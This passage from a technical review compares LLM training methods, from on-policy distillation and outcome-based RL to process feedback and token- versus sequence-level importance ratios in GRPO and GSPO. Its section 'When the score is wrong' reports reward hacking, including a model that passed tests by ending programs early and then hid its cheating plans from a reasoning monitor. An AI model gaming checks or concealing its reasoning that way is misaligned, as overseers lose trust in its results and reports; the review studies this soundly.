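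Cui and colleagues describe the collapse as reward hacking, with the teacher as the reward model. Zhang, Liao and colleagues, using the same student and a larger Qwen3 teacher, traced a similar collapse to the two models' different markers for ending a response. Training suppressed the student's marker, but the student almost never produced the teacher's, so it could not learn that marker through reverse KL. Its answers grew longer and began to repeat. Using the same marker for both models, or leaving end markers out of the update, removed the collapse. The pair that Cui and colleagues used may have had the same mismatch. If so, answers that never end would avoid the penalty on the wrong marker, which would help explain why they scored so well.

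The same experiments give the drift explanation some support. The teacher rarely repeated itself when answering from the original prompt, but did so much more often when continuing the student's text from around the point where repetition began. Its feedback there could not stop the student from repeating itself. The overlap between the two models' probabilities stayed high while the answers got worse, so a developer who monitors only that overlap would miss the failure.

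The updates can also interfere with each other. When Zhang, Liao and colleagues updated a model on a single position, the sampled token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of its score. In ordinary training, where each update covers many positions, it did so only about half the time, because all positions share the same parameters. So a badly mismatched end marker can disturb what the student learns elsewhere. Switching to forward KL only where the student gave too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.5 points.

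Cui and colleagues found two other remedies. Ignoring answers that reached the length limit raised average accuracy from 10.2% to 13.2%, and starting from a student already trained with SFT raised it to 16.4%. The second result is some evidence against the view that the student's own text matters most, because SFT uses text the student didn't write. The teacher's feedback seems to be useful only once the student writes well enough.

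None of these studies isolates the effect of repairing compounding errors. Zhang, Gai and colleagues came closest by comparing SFT and on-policy distillation with a related teacher, and they found that training on the student's own text did not improve accuracy. A direct test would apply the same per-token divergence to the teacher's text in one run and the student's in another, and measure errors by position. If on-policy distillation works by stopping errors from compounding, its advantage should be small at the start of a response and grow towards the end.

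## When feedback on the outcome beats imitation

On-policy distillation trains a model to match the teacher's token probabilities, even when they don't reflect whether the task succeeds. Reinforcement learning on outcomes replaces the teacher with a score for the finished response.

### From one score to a gradient

For a single prompt, the expected score $J$ is a sum over all possible responses:

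$$J(\pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y).$$

The score $R$ may come from a program or a person, so nobody can differentiate it. Nobody needs to, because $R$ does not depend on $\theta$. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, which gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right].$$

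This is the policy gradient. A developer estimates it by sampling responses from the model, computing the gradient of each one's log-probability, and weighting that gradient by the response's score. If the score is 0 or 1, this is the SFT update applied to the model's own successful responses. SFT and the policy gradient method differ in where the responses come from and how much weight each one gets.

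Developers usually subtract a constant baseline $b$ from the score to reduce noise. This doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero. Suppose 60% of the model's vaccine answers contain no commas and $b = 0.6$. Every token then gets a weight of 0.4 in a comma-free answer and −0.6 in an answer with a comma. If the only comma is at token 300, the update also makes the 999 harmless tokens less likely. Over many samples this mostly cancels out, because harmless tokens are about as common in good answers as in bad ones.

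In 2015 and 2016, translation researchers tried two methods that could train models directly on sentence-level measures such as BLEU. MIXER, proposed by Ranzato and colleagues, began with ordinary next-word training, then applied the policy gradient to the last few words of each sentence and gradually extended it towards the beginning. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, sampled several translations of each sentence and minimized their average loss, weighted by the model's probabilities.

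### What a score adds to a demonstration

A learner that is scored on its results can ignore any of the expert's habits that don't affect those results. Foster and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which such a learner needs much less data. Suppose each step has 1,000 possible actions. Half of the first actions lead to a good state, where any second action earns the full reward. The others lead to a bad state, where only half of the second actions earn it. The expert knows which actions work and chooses among them at random.

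An imitation learner that has to output a policy of the same form as the expert's must learn which 500 first actions the expert uses. The number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions. The expert also never enters the bad state, so the demonstrations don't show what to do there.

AggreVaTe does much better, provided the learner is given the value of every action in the states it visits. It can choose its first action at random, and within seven runs it has a 99% chance of reaching the bad state and learning which actions work there. From then on, it always uses one of those as its second action and earns the full reward every time, even though its first action is still random.

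The learner itself has to visit the bad state. Value feedback on the expert's runs would not help, because the expert can recover from any first action, so all first actions look equally good. In this example, though, a single score per run is enough. A random run succeeds 75% of the time, so after four runs the learner has a 99.6% chance of having found a success to repeat.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to imitation, since a learner that always repeated the first action of one demonstration would also earn the full reward. The lower bound doesn't cover such learners because it applies only to learners whose policy has the same form as the expert's. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated example would extend the bound to them.

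Repeating a demonstration doesn't help when every prompt is new. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) studied prompts with many correct answers, any of which will do. They assume that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a small set of candidates, but they let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. If each of 100 prompts has ten correct answers, a demonstrator could favour any of 1,023 non-empty subsets of answers for each prompt. The natural logarithm of the number of possible demonstrators is then about 693, even if a single rule determines what is correct.

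Joshi and colleagues prove that likelihood training can fail in this setting. They also give a learner that does nearly as well as the demonstrator without using scores. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of candidate rules but not on the number of correct answers. Part of the advantage usually credited to rewards therefore comes from modelling what makes an answer correct, which is possible with demonstrations alone.

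Training on a score can also make a student better than its teacher. If the teacher avoids commas in 95% of its answers, a student trained on the comma checker's score can keep improving towards 100%.

Feedback on the outcome works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If one answer in 1,000 has no commas, a batch of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of containing one. When every answer scores 0, the policy gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from the batch. One good demonstration would be more useful, which is a reason to start with SFT.

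### Why a detour through a reward model can help

For many tasks, no program can score the answer. In these cases, developers often train a reward model on human preferences and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives the language model's answers. It is not obvious why this should work better than DPO, which trains the language model directly on the same preferences.

Swamy and colleagues proved that under idealized conditions it does not. A reward model $r$ predicts that people will prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(y^+)-r(y^-))$. Suppose that the possible reward models are exactly the functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for policies $\pi$ that the language model could represent. Fitting the reward model then amounts to choosing a policy, which we can call $\hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, or randomness, next looks for the policy $\pi'$ that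 maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi'}\left[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\right] + \text{entropy}(\pi') = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

The maximum is at $\pi' = \hat\pi$, the policy that direct likelihood training on the preferences would produce. A similar theorem holds for DPO and its reference model if the policy class contains the best solution. Both results assume perfect optimization.

In practice, training a reward model first did help. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open models, to summarize posts, using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. Offline training used the original preference pairs. In online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair. The reward model had the same starting point and training data as the offline policy. With GPT-4o as judge, online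 training won by 10 to 12 percentage points across different amounts of preference data. It also improved a model that had already completed offline training, with no new human labels.

They then examined several possible explanations:

| Possible reason for the online advantage | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own text is valuable in itself | The labels come from a reward model trained on the same preferences, so they add no information about what people want |
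| Online training stays closer to the reference model | Both conditions used the same penalty, and the gap remained |
| More samples make optimization easier | Nearly tripling the amount of data barely changed the win rate |
| Reward models benefit from more varied data | Online training still helped when all the preference data came from one model |
| Reward models generalize better to unfamiliar text | They did, but they were also more accurate on familiar text, which this explanation leaves unexplained |

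Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that some of these factors may contribute, but they favour the explanation that checking is simpler than generating. For a maze, a reward model only has to recognize paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction in every cell. If a network needs less data to learn simple functions, a set of preferences too small for learning to write good summaries can still be enough for learning to judge them. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good at picking the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.

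The explanation also predicts that the advantage will disappear when checking an output is as hard as writing one. With two-word summaries, online training gained at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the score was ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with a reference summary, so judging a summary perfectly would require knowing the reference.

These controls are less decisive than they look. Two-word summaries also leave almost no room for errors to build up, so exposure bias would predict the same result. In the ROUGE-L control, the learned reward model could not have known the references for new posts, and most explanations predict that online training with a poor reward model would not help.

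The puzzle also arises only for reward models trained on a fixed set of preferences. When a program checks each new answer, every sample adds new information, so an advantage over offline training is unsurprising.

### The price of one late score

Unlike a single score at the end, process feedback scores every step and so identifies which one went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. A reward model trained on these labels, used to choose among many sampled solutions, picked a correct one for 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% for a reward model trained on final answers. Step labels are expensive, though, and it was unclear whether they were necessary.

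Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that in one important sense they are not. Given $n$ recorded runs with only a total score between 0 and 1, a learner can use least squares to fit step rewards whose sums match the totals. It can then pass these estimates to any algorithm that needs step rewards. The resulting error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most of order

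$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Outcome feedback is therefore no harder than process feedback, apart from factors polynomial in $H$.

The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in some state and how often the recorded runs did. In many control problems this is far smaller than the corresponding ratio for whole runs, because different runs pass through the same states. In text generation the two ratios are equal, because the state is the whole prefix, so the final prefix and token together are the complete response. If the new policy makes each token of some 1,000-token answer 1.01 times as likely as before, the ratio for that answer is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. Process feedback normally needs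 the same kind of coverage, so the comparison between outcome and process feedback still holds, but both guarantees may be of little use.

Later work found that seeing only the total reward increases the number of runs needed modestly in some settings and greatly in others. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) allow up to one point per step and prove that, with good coverage, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs. They attribute one factor of $H$ to seeing only the total, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid it.

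Learning is much harder when the score is 1 only if every step succeeds. Ren and Xie prove that a learner with a fixed dataset may then need on the order of $2^H$ runs for a task with $H$ steps, even with good coverage of individual actions. For 20 steps, that is about a million runs. The comma rule is also an all-or-nothing score, but a model that already passes 60% of the time gets informative scores from the start. The exponential requirement is a worst case and need not apply to such a model.

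Learning from only the total reward can be hard even when runs are short. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a learner that collects its own runs, and the number of runs it needs grows only polynomially with $H$. But the paper also constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on $d$ features. The number of runs needed there grows as $d^2$ if the learner sees the reward for each step, but exponentially in $d$ if it sees only the total.

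Another way to lose information is for later steps to blur the effect of earlier ones. In the model that Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, analyses, each step keeps only a fraction $\eta$ of the signal about an earlier choice. From $n$ final scores, a learner can judge choices up to about

$$\frac{\log(n\Delta^2)}{\log(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end, where $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the original signal. With 10,000 runs, $\Delta^2 = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.85$, this is about 47 steps, and doubling the data adds only about four more. Sampling more answers to the same prompt is also of limited help. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most ten independent ones.

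The signal from an early choice fades only when that choice has little effect on the current policy's chance of success, so a wrong choice then does little harm for now. A comma at token 300 ruins the score no matter what follows, so its signal doesn't fade. Fading is a more serious problem when an early choice would help only a more skilled model, because the current model's scores then contain no information about the choice's value.

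*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a doctoral thesis, estimates that training a verifier takes about 6.7 times as many examples with outcome feedback as with process feedback for 20-step reasoning chains, and 21.7 times as many for 100-step chains. These estimates suggest a noticeable but manageable gap. Both ratios equal $H/\ln H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, which is within the polynomial limit that Jia and colleagues proved.

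Recent experiments give mixed evidence on outcome feedback. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), agents analysed data over several steps. Those trained with process rewards reached 78.7% accuracy on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, higher than those trained on outcomes alone. With outcome rewards, the model's outputs became much less varied and the reward stopped rising after 200 training steps.

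Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that a model can learn to judge the steps of a solution without step labels. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right. Only that last prediction earns a reward. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score for finding the first wrong step from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. Checking the steps helps the model predict the outcome, so rewarding correct predictions also reinforces careful checking.

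The gain was much smaller for agent tasks, from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues expect the method to work less well when success doesn't depend mainly on individual steps, or when the model can guess the outcome without checking them. Their result also concerns a model that judges solutions, and learning to write solutions may require more feedback.

### Does reinforcement learning generalize better?

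Outcome training might also teach skills that transfer better, as Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. In one of their tasks, a card game, models had to combine four numbers to reach 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. SFT made models worse under the changed rule, while reinforcement learning made them better. A navigation task gave a similar result.

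*Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) lists studies that found the same pattern in document classification, translation and medical questions, including one in which reinforcement learning beat SFT by 8 points on unfamiliar medical questions. But *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the conditions varied a great deal. Chu and colleagues, for example, did not train on long written reasoning. Many comparisons also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether it applied a new one more widely.

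In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training data could explain the difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem raised mathematics scores about as much but did worse on the other tasks.

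That comparison gave reinforcement learning far more text to learn from, since it sampled eight solutions per problem. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT the same number of correct solutions, about 39,000, most of the gap closed. Adding about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers closed the rest. Larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods, which Hou and colleagues think is why the skills transferred. Because even wrong solutions helped, SFT's improvement can't have come only from selecting solutions by their outcome.

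Solutions from a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning transferred better than solutions from the stronger Qwen3-14B. The best large dataset took 90% of its solutions from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it beat reinforcement learning. So good generalization doesn't require the reward objective once suitable text exists. But most of that text came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT could have reached this result without reinforcement learning.

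Some of the apparent difference in reasoning may be a difference in format. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, a model trained with SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so many of the model's answers were probably in a format the grading software couldn't read.

As for forgetting, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT quickly added highly specialized internal features, while reinforcement learning largely preserved those of the base model. Training on the model's own text could produce this difference even without the reward. Consistent with this, Zhang, Gai and colleagues found little forgetting with SFT when the teacher came from the same base model.

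The evidence therefore points more to the data than to the objective. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that SFT's poor generalization may reflect unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent limit. However, the evidence does not separate the benefit of the model's own text from the harm of a mismatched teacher, because text from a related model changes both. A direct test would compare three SFT runs with equal amounts of text. The first would use all solutions repeatedly sampled from the model being trained, the second only the correct ones, and the third solutions from an unrelated teacher.

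### When the score is wrong

The main objection to outcome training is that it improves whatever the score measures, including the score's mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the checker and scores 1, while honest answers score 0.5. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the reference model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

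About 13% of this policy's answers exploit the flaw at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 96% do at $\beta = 0.05$. Answers that exploit a flaw can therefore be very rare before training and make up most of the output afterwards, and halving the penalty coefficient can be enough to cause this.

This happens with real models. In the 2026 experiments by Yoon and colleagues, reinforcement learning on a rule checker improved rule-keeping but made the answers worse. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learned to pass programming tests by ending the program before all the tests had run. When the researchers also penalized plans to cheat in the model's written reasoning, it learned to hide the plans and kept cheating.

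Process feedback does not reliably solve the problem. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that outcome rewards are hard to exploit when the checker is trustworthy, whereas process rewards usually come from learned models, which can be biased. Adding up step scores can also give a high reward to a chain that contains errors. In an example from Emadi, a 100-step chain with 99% accuracy per step earns an average of 99 points out of 100, but all its steps are correct only 37% of the time.

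Imitation is less likely to teach a model to exploit a checker, because it doesn't search for high-scoring behaviour that the teacher never showed. But if the teacher has learned to exploit a checker, its students can learn to do the same from its answers.

### Conditions that favour each method

- SFT is likely to win when good demonstrations are available, the student can represent the demonstrator, and much of what makes an answer good is missing from any available score. It is also the better start when the model almost never succeeds by itself.
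- On-policy distillation needs a teacher whose token probabilities track success on the student's own text. It has the most to offer when the student can't copy the teacher exactly, or when the teacher's next-token advice is better than its sampled answers.
- Offline preference training, such as DPO, should do about as well as reinforcement learning with a learned reward model if judging an answer is as hard as writing it. It also avoids the cost of sampling.
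- Reinforcement learning on outcomes wins when answers are much easier to check than to write, the model already succeeds some of the time, and the checker is hard to fool. It is the natural choice for surpassing the teacher.
- Process feedback is worth its extra cost when success requires many correct steps in a row and complete successes are rare, provided that the step scores are themselves trustworthy.

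## Turning one score per response into token updates

A score for a whole response can change a model only through the response's tokens, because the model's parameters only set next-token probabilities. When the model being trained generated the response, every token gets the same weight in the policy gradient, and token-level and sequence-level objectives don't conflict. The choice between them matters when a slightly different model generated the response, which is nearly always the case.

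### Samples from a slightly different model

Developers usually generate responses with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute gradients with a separate training engine such as Megatron. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, note that the two engines can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters, because they do the arithmetic differently. Generating long responses is also slow, so developers often use one large batch for several updates, and by the last update the model differs from the one that generated the batch.

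Importance ratios correct for the difference. Let $\mu$ be the model that wrote the response and $\pi_\theta$ the one in training. The token ratio and the sequence ratio are

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}, \qquad w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} w_t.$$

Weighting by the sequence ratio means that if the model in training is twice as likely to write a response as $\mu$ was, that response's score counts double. With these weights, the scores of samples from $\mu$ average out to the expected score of $\pi_\theta$ over many samples.

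The problem is that the product can become very large or very small. A thousand token ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, and a thousand ratios of 0.99 multiply to about 0.00004. In practice, some ratios are above 1 and others are below it, so they partly cancel. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the logarithm of the sequence ratio, measured on 217,454 responses, had a standard deviation of about 0.0304 times the square root of the length. A response one standard deviation above the middle therefore has a ratio of 2.6 at 1,000 tokens and 21 at 10,000.

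*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the sequence ratio as $(1+\chi^2)^H-1$ if the token ratios are independent, where $\chi^2$ measures the mismatch at one token and $H$ is the number of tokens. With the spread that Mao and colleagues found, the variance is about 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and about 10,000 at 10,000 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, a batch of 1,000 responses then has an effective sample size of about 400 at 1,000 tokens. At 10,000 tokens, a few responses with huge ratios dominate the update.

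### GRPO and GSPO

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) uses token ratios. It works as follows:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and score each one.
2. Compute each response's advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, within its group. If six of ten vaccine answers have no commas, those six get 0.82 and the other four get −1.22.
3. Compute the ratio $w_{i,t}$ for every token.
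4. Update the model to increase the average of $g(w_{i,t},A_i)$, taken first over the tokens of each response and then over the group, where

$$g(w,A) = \min\bigl(wA,\ \text{clip}(w,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr).$$

Clipping limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Once a token in a good response is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as it was under the old model, raising its probability further doesn't increase the objective, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a token in a bad response once its ratio falls below $1-\varepsilon$.

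Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed GSPO, which keeps the groups and advantages but gives each response one length-normalized ratio,

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|},$$

and clips whole responses. The update increases the average of $g(s_i,A_i)$ over the group.

GSPO gives every token in a response the same gradient weight, $s_i$, whereas GRPO weights each token by its own ratio, $w_{i,t}$. If every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, $s_i$ is also 1.01, while the product of the ratios is about 21,000. Zheng, Liu and colleagues therefore used different clipping ranges, allowing token ratios from 0.8 to 1.27 in GRPO but sequence ratios only from 0.9997 to 1.0004 in GSPO. GRPO would not clip a good response with a ratio of 1.01 at every token, but GSPO would leave the whole response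 out of the gradient.

### The token objective as an approximation

GSPO came from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. Five months later, some of the same people gave a justification for token ratios. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token ratio as $w_t = 1+\delta_t$, where $\delta_t$ is small if the two models are close. Multiplying out the product gives

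$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) = 1+\sum_t\delta_t+\sum_{s<t}\delta_s\delta_t+\dots \approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t.$$

The derivative of $\delta_t$ is $w_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, because $\mu$ is fixed. For one sampled response, the two gradients are therefore

$$\text{exact: } R\,w(y)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad \text{approximate: } R\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

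The approximate gradient uses only token ratios, so a token-level objective can raise a sequence-level score as long as the models stay close. The longer the response, the closer they must be. Over 1,000 tokens with $\delta_t = 0.0001$, the product of the token ratios is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With $\delta_t = 0.001$ the two values are 2.72 and 2, and with $\delta_t = 0.01$ they are about 21,000 and 11.

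Zheng, Lin and colleagues split the token ratio into the two sources of error, with $\pi_{\text{old}}$ standing for the old parameters run in the training engine:

$$w_t = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{different engines}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}}_{\text{staleness}}.$$

The approximation fails if either factor is far from 1. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks for each token, are especially prone to this problem. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that a single update changed about 10% of the subnetworks that the model used for the same response. A technique called Routing Replay records which subnetworks were active earlier and reuses them during the update.

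The experiments trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. The inference engine ran at 8-bit precision and the training engine at 16-bit, which made the mismatch deliberately large. Each update used 1,024 responses, and the runs took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours in total.

| Updates per batch | What happened |
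| --- | --- |
| 1 | The plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable and scored highest. Without the ratios, training soon collapsed. |
| 2 | Training collapsed early without clipping or without Routing Replay. Replaying the training engine's choice of subnetworks worked best. |
| 4 | Both remedies were again necessary, but replaying the inference engine's choice worked better. |
| 8 | Replaying the inference engine's choice again worked better, and replaying the training engine's could not keep training stable. |

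With one update per batch, the samples are fresh and only the engines differ, so the collapse shows that numerical mismatch alone can make training fail. The experiments support the condition that the two models must be close, but they don't show that token ratios beat GSPO, because Zheng, Lin and colleagues did not include GSPO in the comparison.

### The case for each unit

Zheng, Liu and colleagues argue that the unit of correction should match the unit of reward, which is the whole response. In their view, a ratio based on a single sampled token cannot correct a distribution and only adds noise, which builds up over long responses. In their tests, GSPO learned faster than GRPO with the same compute, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. It also didn't need Routing Replay. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO for all its training of agents on long tasks, citing the high variance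 of token ratios.

An average over many prefixes can be right even if each contributes only one token, which weakens the argument from single samples. GSPO's ratio is not a correct importance weight either. Taking the $T$-th root turns a sequence ratio of 21,000 into 1.01, and Zhang, Ye and colleagues point out that the result is biased. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of GSPO with and without its ratio as a weight, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped on the same kind of Qwen3 model that GSPO's designers had used. GSPO's benefit may therefore come from discarding responses whose probabilities have changed too much.

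Han and Hu describe the choice between sequence and token ratios as a tradeoff between bias and stability. Unclipped sequence ratios give an unbiased gradient of the true objective, but with enormous variance. Token ratios are much more stable numerically, but they give an unbiased gradient of a substitute objective. That objective corrects the choice of each token but leaves the prefixes as sampled from the old model, a gap much like exposure bias. The substitute objective guarantees improvement only over the model as the inference engine runs it. If that version is worse than the one in the training engine, a successful update can still leave the trained model worse than before.

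Clipping also affects the two kinds of ratio differently. Han and Hu show that subtracting the group's mean reward is enough to keep clipped sequence ratios insensitive to a constant added to every reward, but generally leaves a bias in the gradient for clipped token ratios. They recommend also subtracting the average weighted gradient over the vocabulary at each prefix.

Another option is to weight each token by the product $w_1w_2\cdots w_t$, which corrects for exactly the text up to that point. Zhang, Ye and colleagues prove that this removes the prefix bias and has lower variance than the full sequence ratio, which also includes later tokens that add only noise. Their method had the best average on mathematics problems with a Python tool, ahead of GRPO and GSPO with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. The proof assumes a separate advantage for each token, but in practice every token gets the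 score of a response that the old model finished, so some bias remains.

In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use token ratios as weights and separately drop an entire response if its token probabilities have moved too far on average. With samples about four updates old, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 6,000 updates, and its accuracy on AIME problems rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. When they masked individual tokens instead of dropping responses, training collapsed near update 1,200.

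They motivate the test with a bound on the error of the substitute objective, $A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage and $\bar\kappa$ is the KL divergence per token, taking the worst prefix at each position. At 1,000 tokens, $\bar\kappa$ would have to be below one millionth for the bound to fall below $A_{\max}$. Their test accepted responses that averaged up to 0.005 on a measure that understates the divergence, so the test is supported by the experiment rather than by the bound. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives tighter bounds, one of which grows only linearly with length, and also drops whole sequences.

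Averaging over a response can hide a single bad token. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that training collapse often began with one or a few tokens that had a probability above 0.4 in the inference engine but about 0.01 in the training engine. In a 30,000-token response that is otherwise unchanged, one such token lowers the length-normalized ratio only to about 0.9999, well inside GSPO's clipping range. Some sequence-level corrections failed in these cases, but a filter on individual tokens worked. In the experiments of *Beyond Precision* (2026), however, both token-level and sequence-level corrections sometimes only delayed the collapse.

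Working at the sequence level has a clearer advantage in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right, and so have no convenient probability for a token given only the text before it. Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treated the whole output as one action and estimated its probability with a lower bound. The raw sequence ratio was unusable until they divided its logarithm by the output's length. With one 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on Sudoku then rose from 15.7% to 86.0%, while an earlier token-level method reached 22.2%.

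### Length bias in clipping

Any fixed clipping range treats short and long responses differently, because the logarithm of the sequence ratio spreads out with the square root of the length. A fixed limit on the full ratio catches more long responses. GSPO's limit on the length-normalized ratio allows the logarithm to grow in proportion to length, which is faster than the spread, so it catches more short ones. Mao and colleagues make the limit itself grow with the square root of the length. Combining their measured spread with typical limits gives the share of responses outside the range:

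| Limit | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ratio up to 1.667 | 60% | 87% |
| Length-normalized ratio up to 1.0004 (GSPO) | 68% | 19% |
| Logarithm of the full ratio up to $0.03\sqrt{T}$ | 32% | 32% |

These figures assume matching lower limits. Actual clipping is rarer, because the upper limit affects only good responses and the lower limit only bad ones.

With the fixed limit on the full ratio, responses grew very long and filled with padding. Mao and colleagues suggest that long wrong answers went unpenalized because the algorithm clipped them. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the square-root limit ended with an average of 49.0% on three mathematics benchmarks, against 47.1% for GRPO, 46.8% for GSPO and 46.1% for the fixed limit. GSPO beat GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model but not on this one, so its advantage may be largely confined to mixture-of-experts models.

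Length has a second effect in GRPO and GSPO, which divide each response's gradient by its number of tokens. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens then gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that this division lowered performance, as their approximation predicts. But Hu, Zhang and colleagues found that training broke down without it, with 45.3% of responses reaching the length limit 150 updates after they removed it.

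The different baselines probably explain the disagreement. Hu, Zhang and colleagues sample one response per prompt and subtract the mean score of the whole batch. Suppose half the responses succeed with 1,000 tokens each and half fail with 3,000. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, but without dividing by response length, the failures carry three times the total weight of the successes. Zheng, Lin and colleagues compare responses to the same prompt, which are often closer in length, so the imbalance should be smaller.

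### Several turns

In a multi-turn agent task, the value of an early turn depends on how well the model handles the later ones. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each turn as a separate decision-maker and updates the turns in reverse order. For a three-turn task, the algorithm first trains the third turn on the advantage of the whole run. It then multiplies that advantage by the ratio of the third turn's new probability to its old one, and trains the second turn on the result. It trains the first turn last. The algorithm therefore trains each turn against later turns that have already improved, and Hu, Fu and colleagues prove that it converges to the best policy under idealized conditions.

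They tested it on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps, and on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, a test of function calling. Average success over both was:

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPO (learns a separate value model) | 42.8% | 39.4% |
| GRPO | 40.9% | 42.4% |
| GSPO | 37.4% | 39.3% |
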